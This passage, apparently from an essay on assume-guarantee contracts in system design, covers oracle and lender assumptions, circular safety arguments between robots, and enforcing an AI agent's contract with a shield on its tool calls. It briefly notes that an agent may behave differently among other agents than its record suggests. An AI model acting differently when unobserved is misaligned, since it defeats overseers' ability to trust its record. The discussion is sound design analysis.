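The oracle's guarantee doesn't imply the lender's assumption, so the combination can be unsafe even when each component has been formally verified. Writing the contracts down exposes this gap before anyone deposits money, if the designers state the lender's assumption honestly.

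Contracts can also refer to each other. Suppose each of two robots guarantees to do its share of braking at every step, as long as the other has done so at every earlier step. Neither can be the first to fail, so both always do their share. This circular argument works for safety but not for liveness. If each robot guarantees to go through a doorway after the other has, both can wait forever without violating their contracts.

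An AI agent can be a component in such a system if something enforces its guarantee. A shield on the agent's tool calls can enforce a contract whichever model the agent uses. A record of good behaviour isn't enough, because the agent may behave differently among other agents. For traders on outside exchanges, who are under no contract, the designer has to justify a bound in some other way or cap the loss when the bound fails, as the withdrawal limit does.
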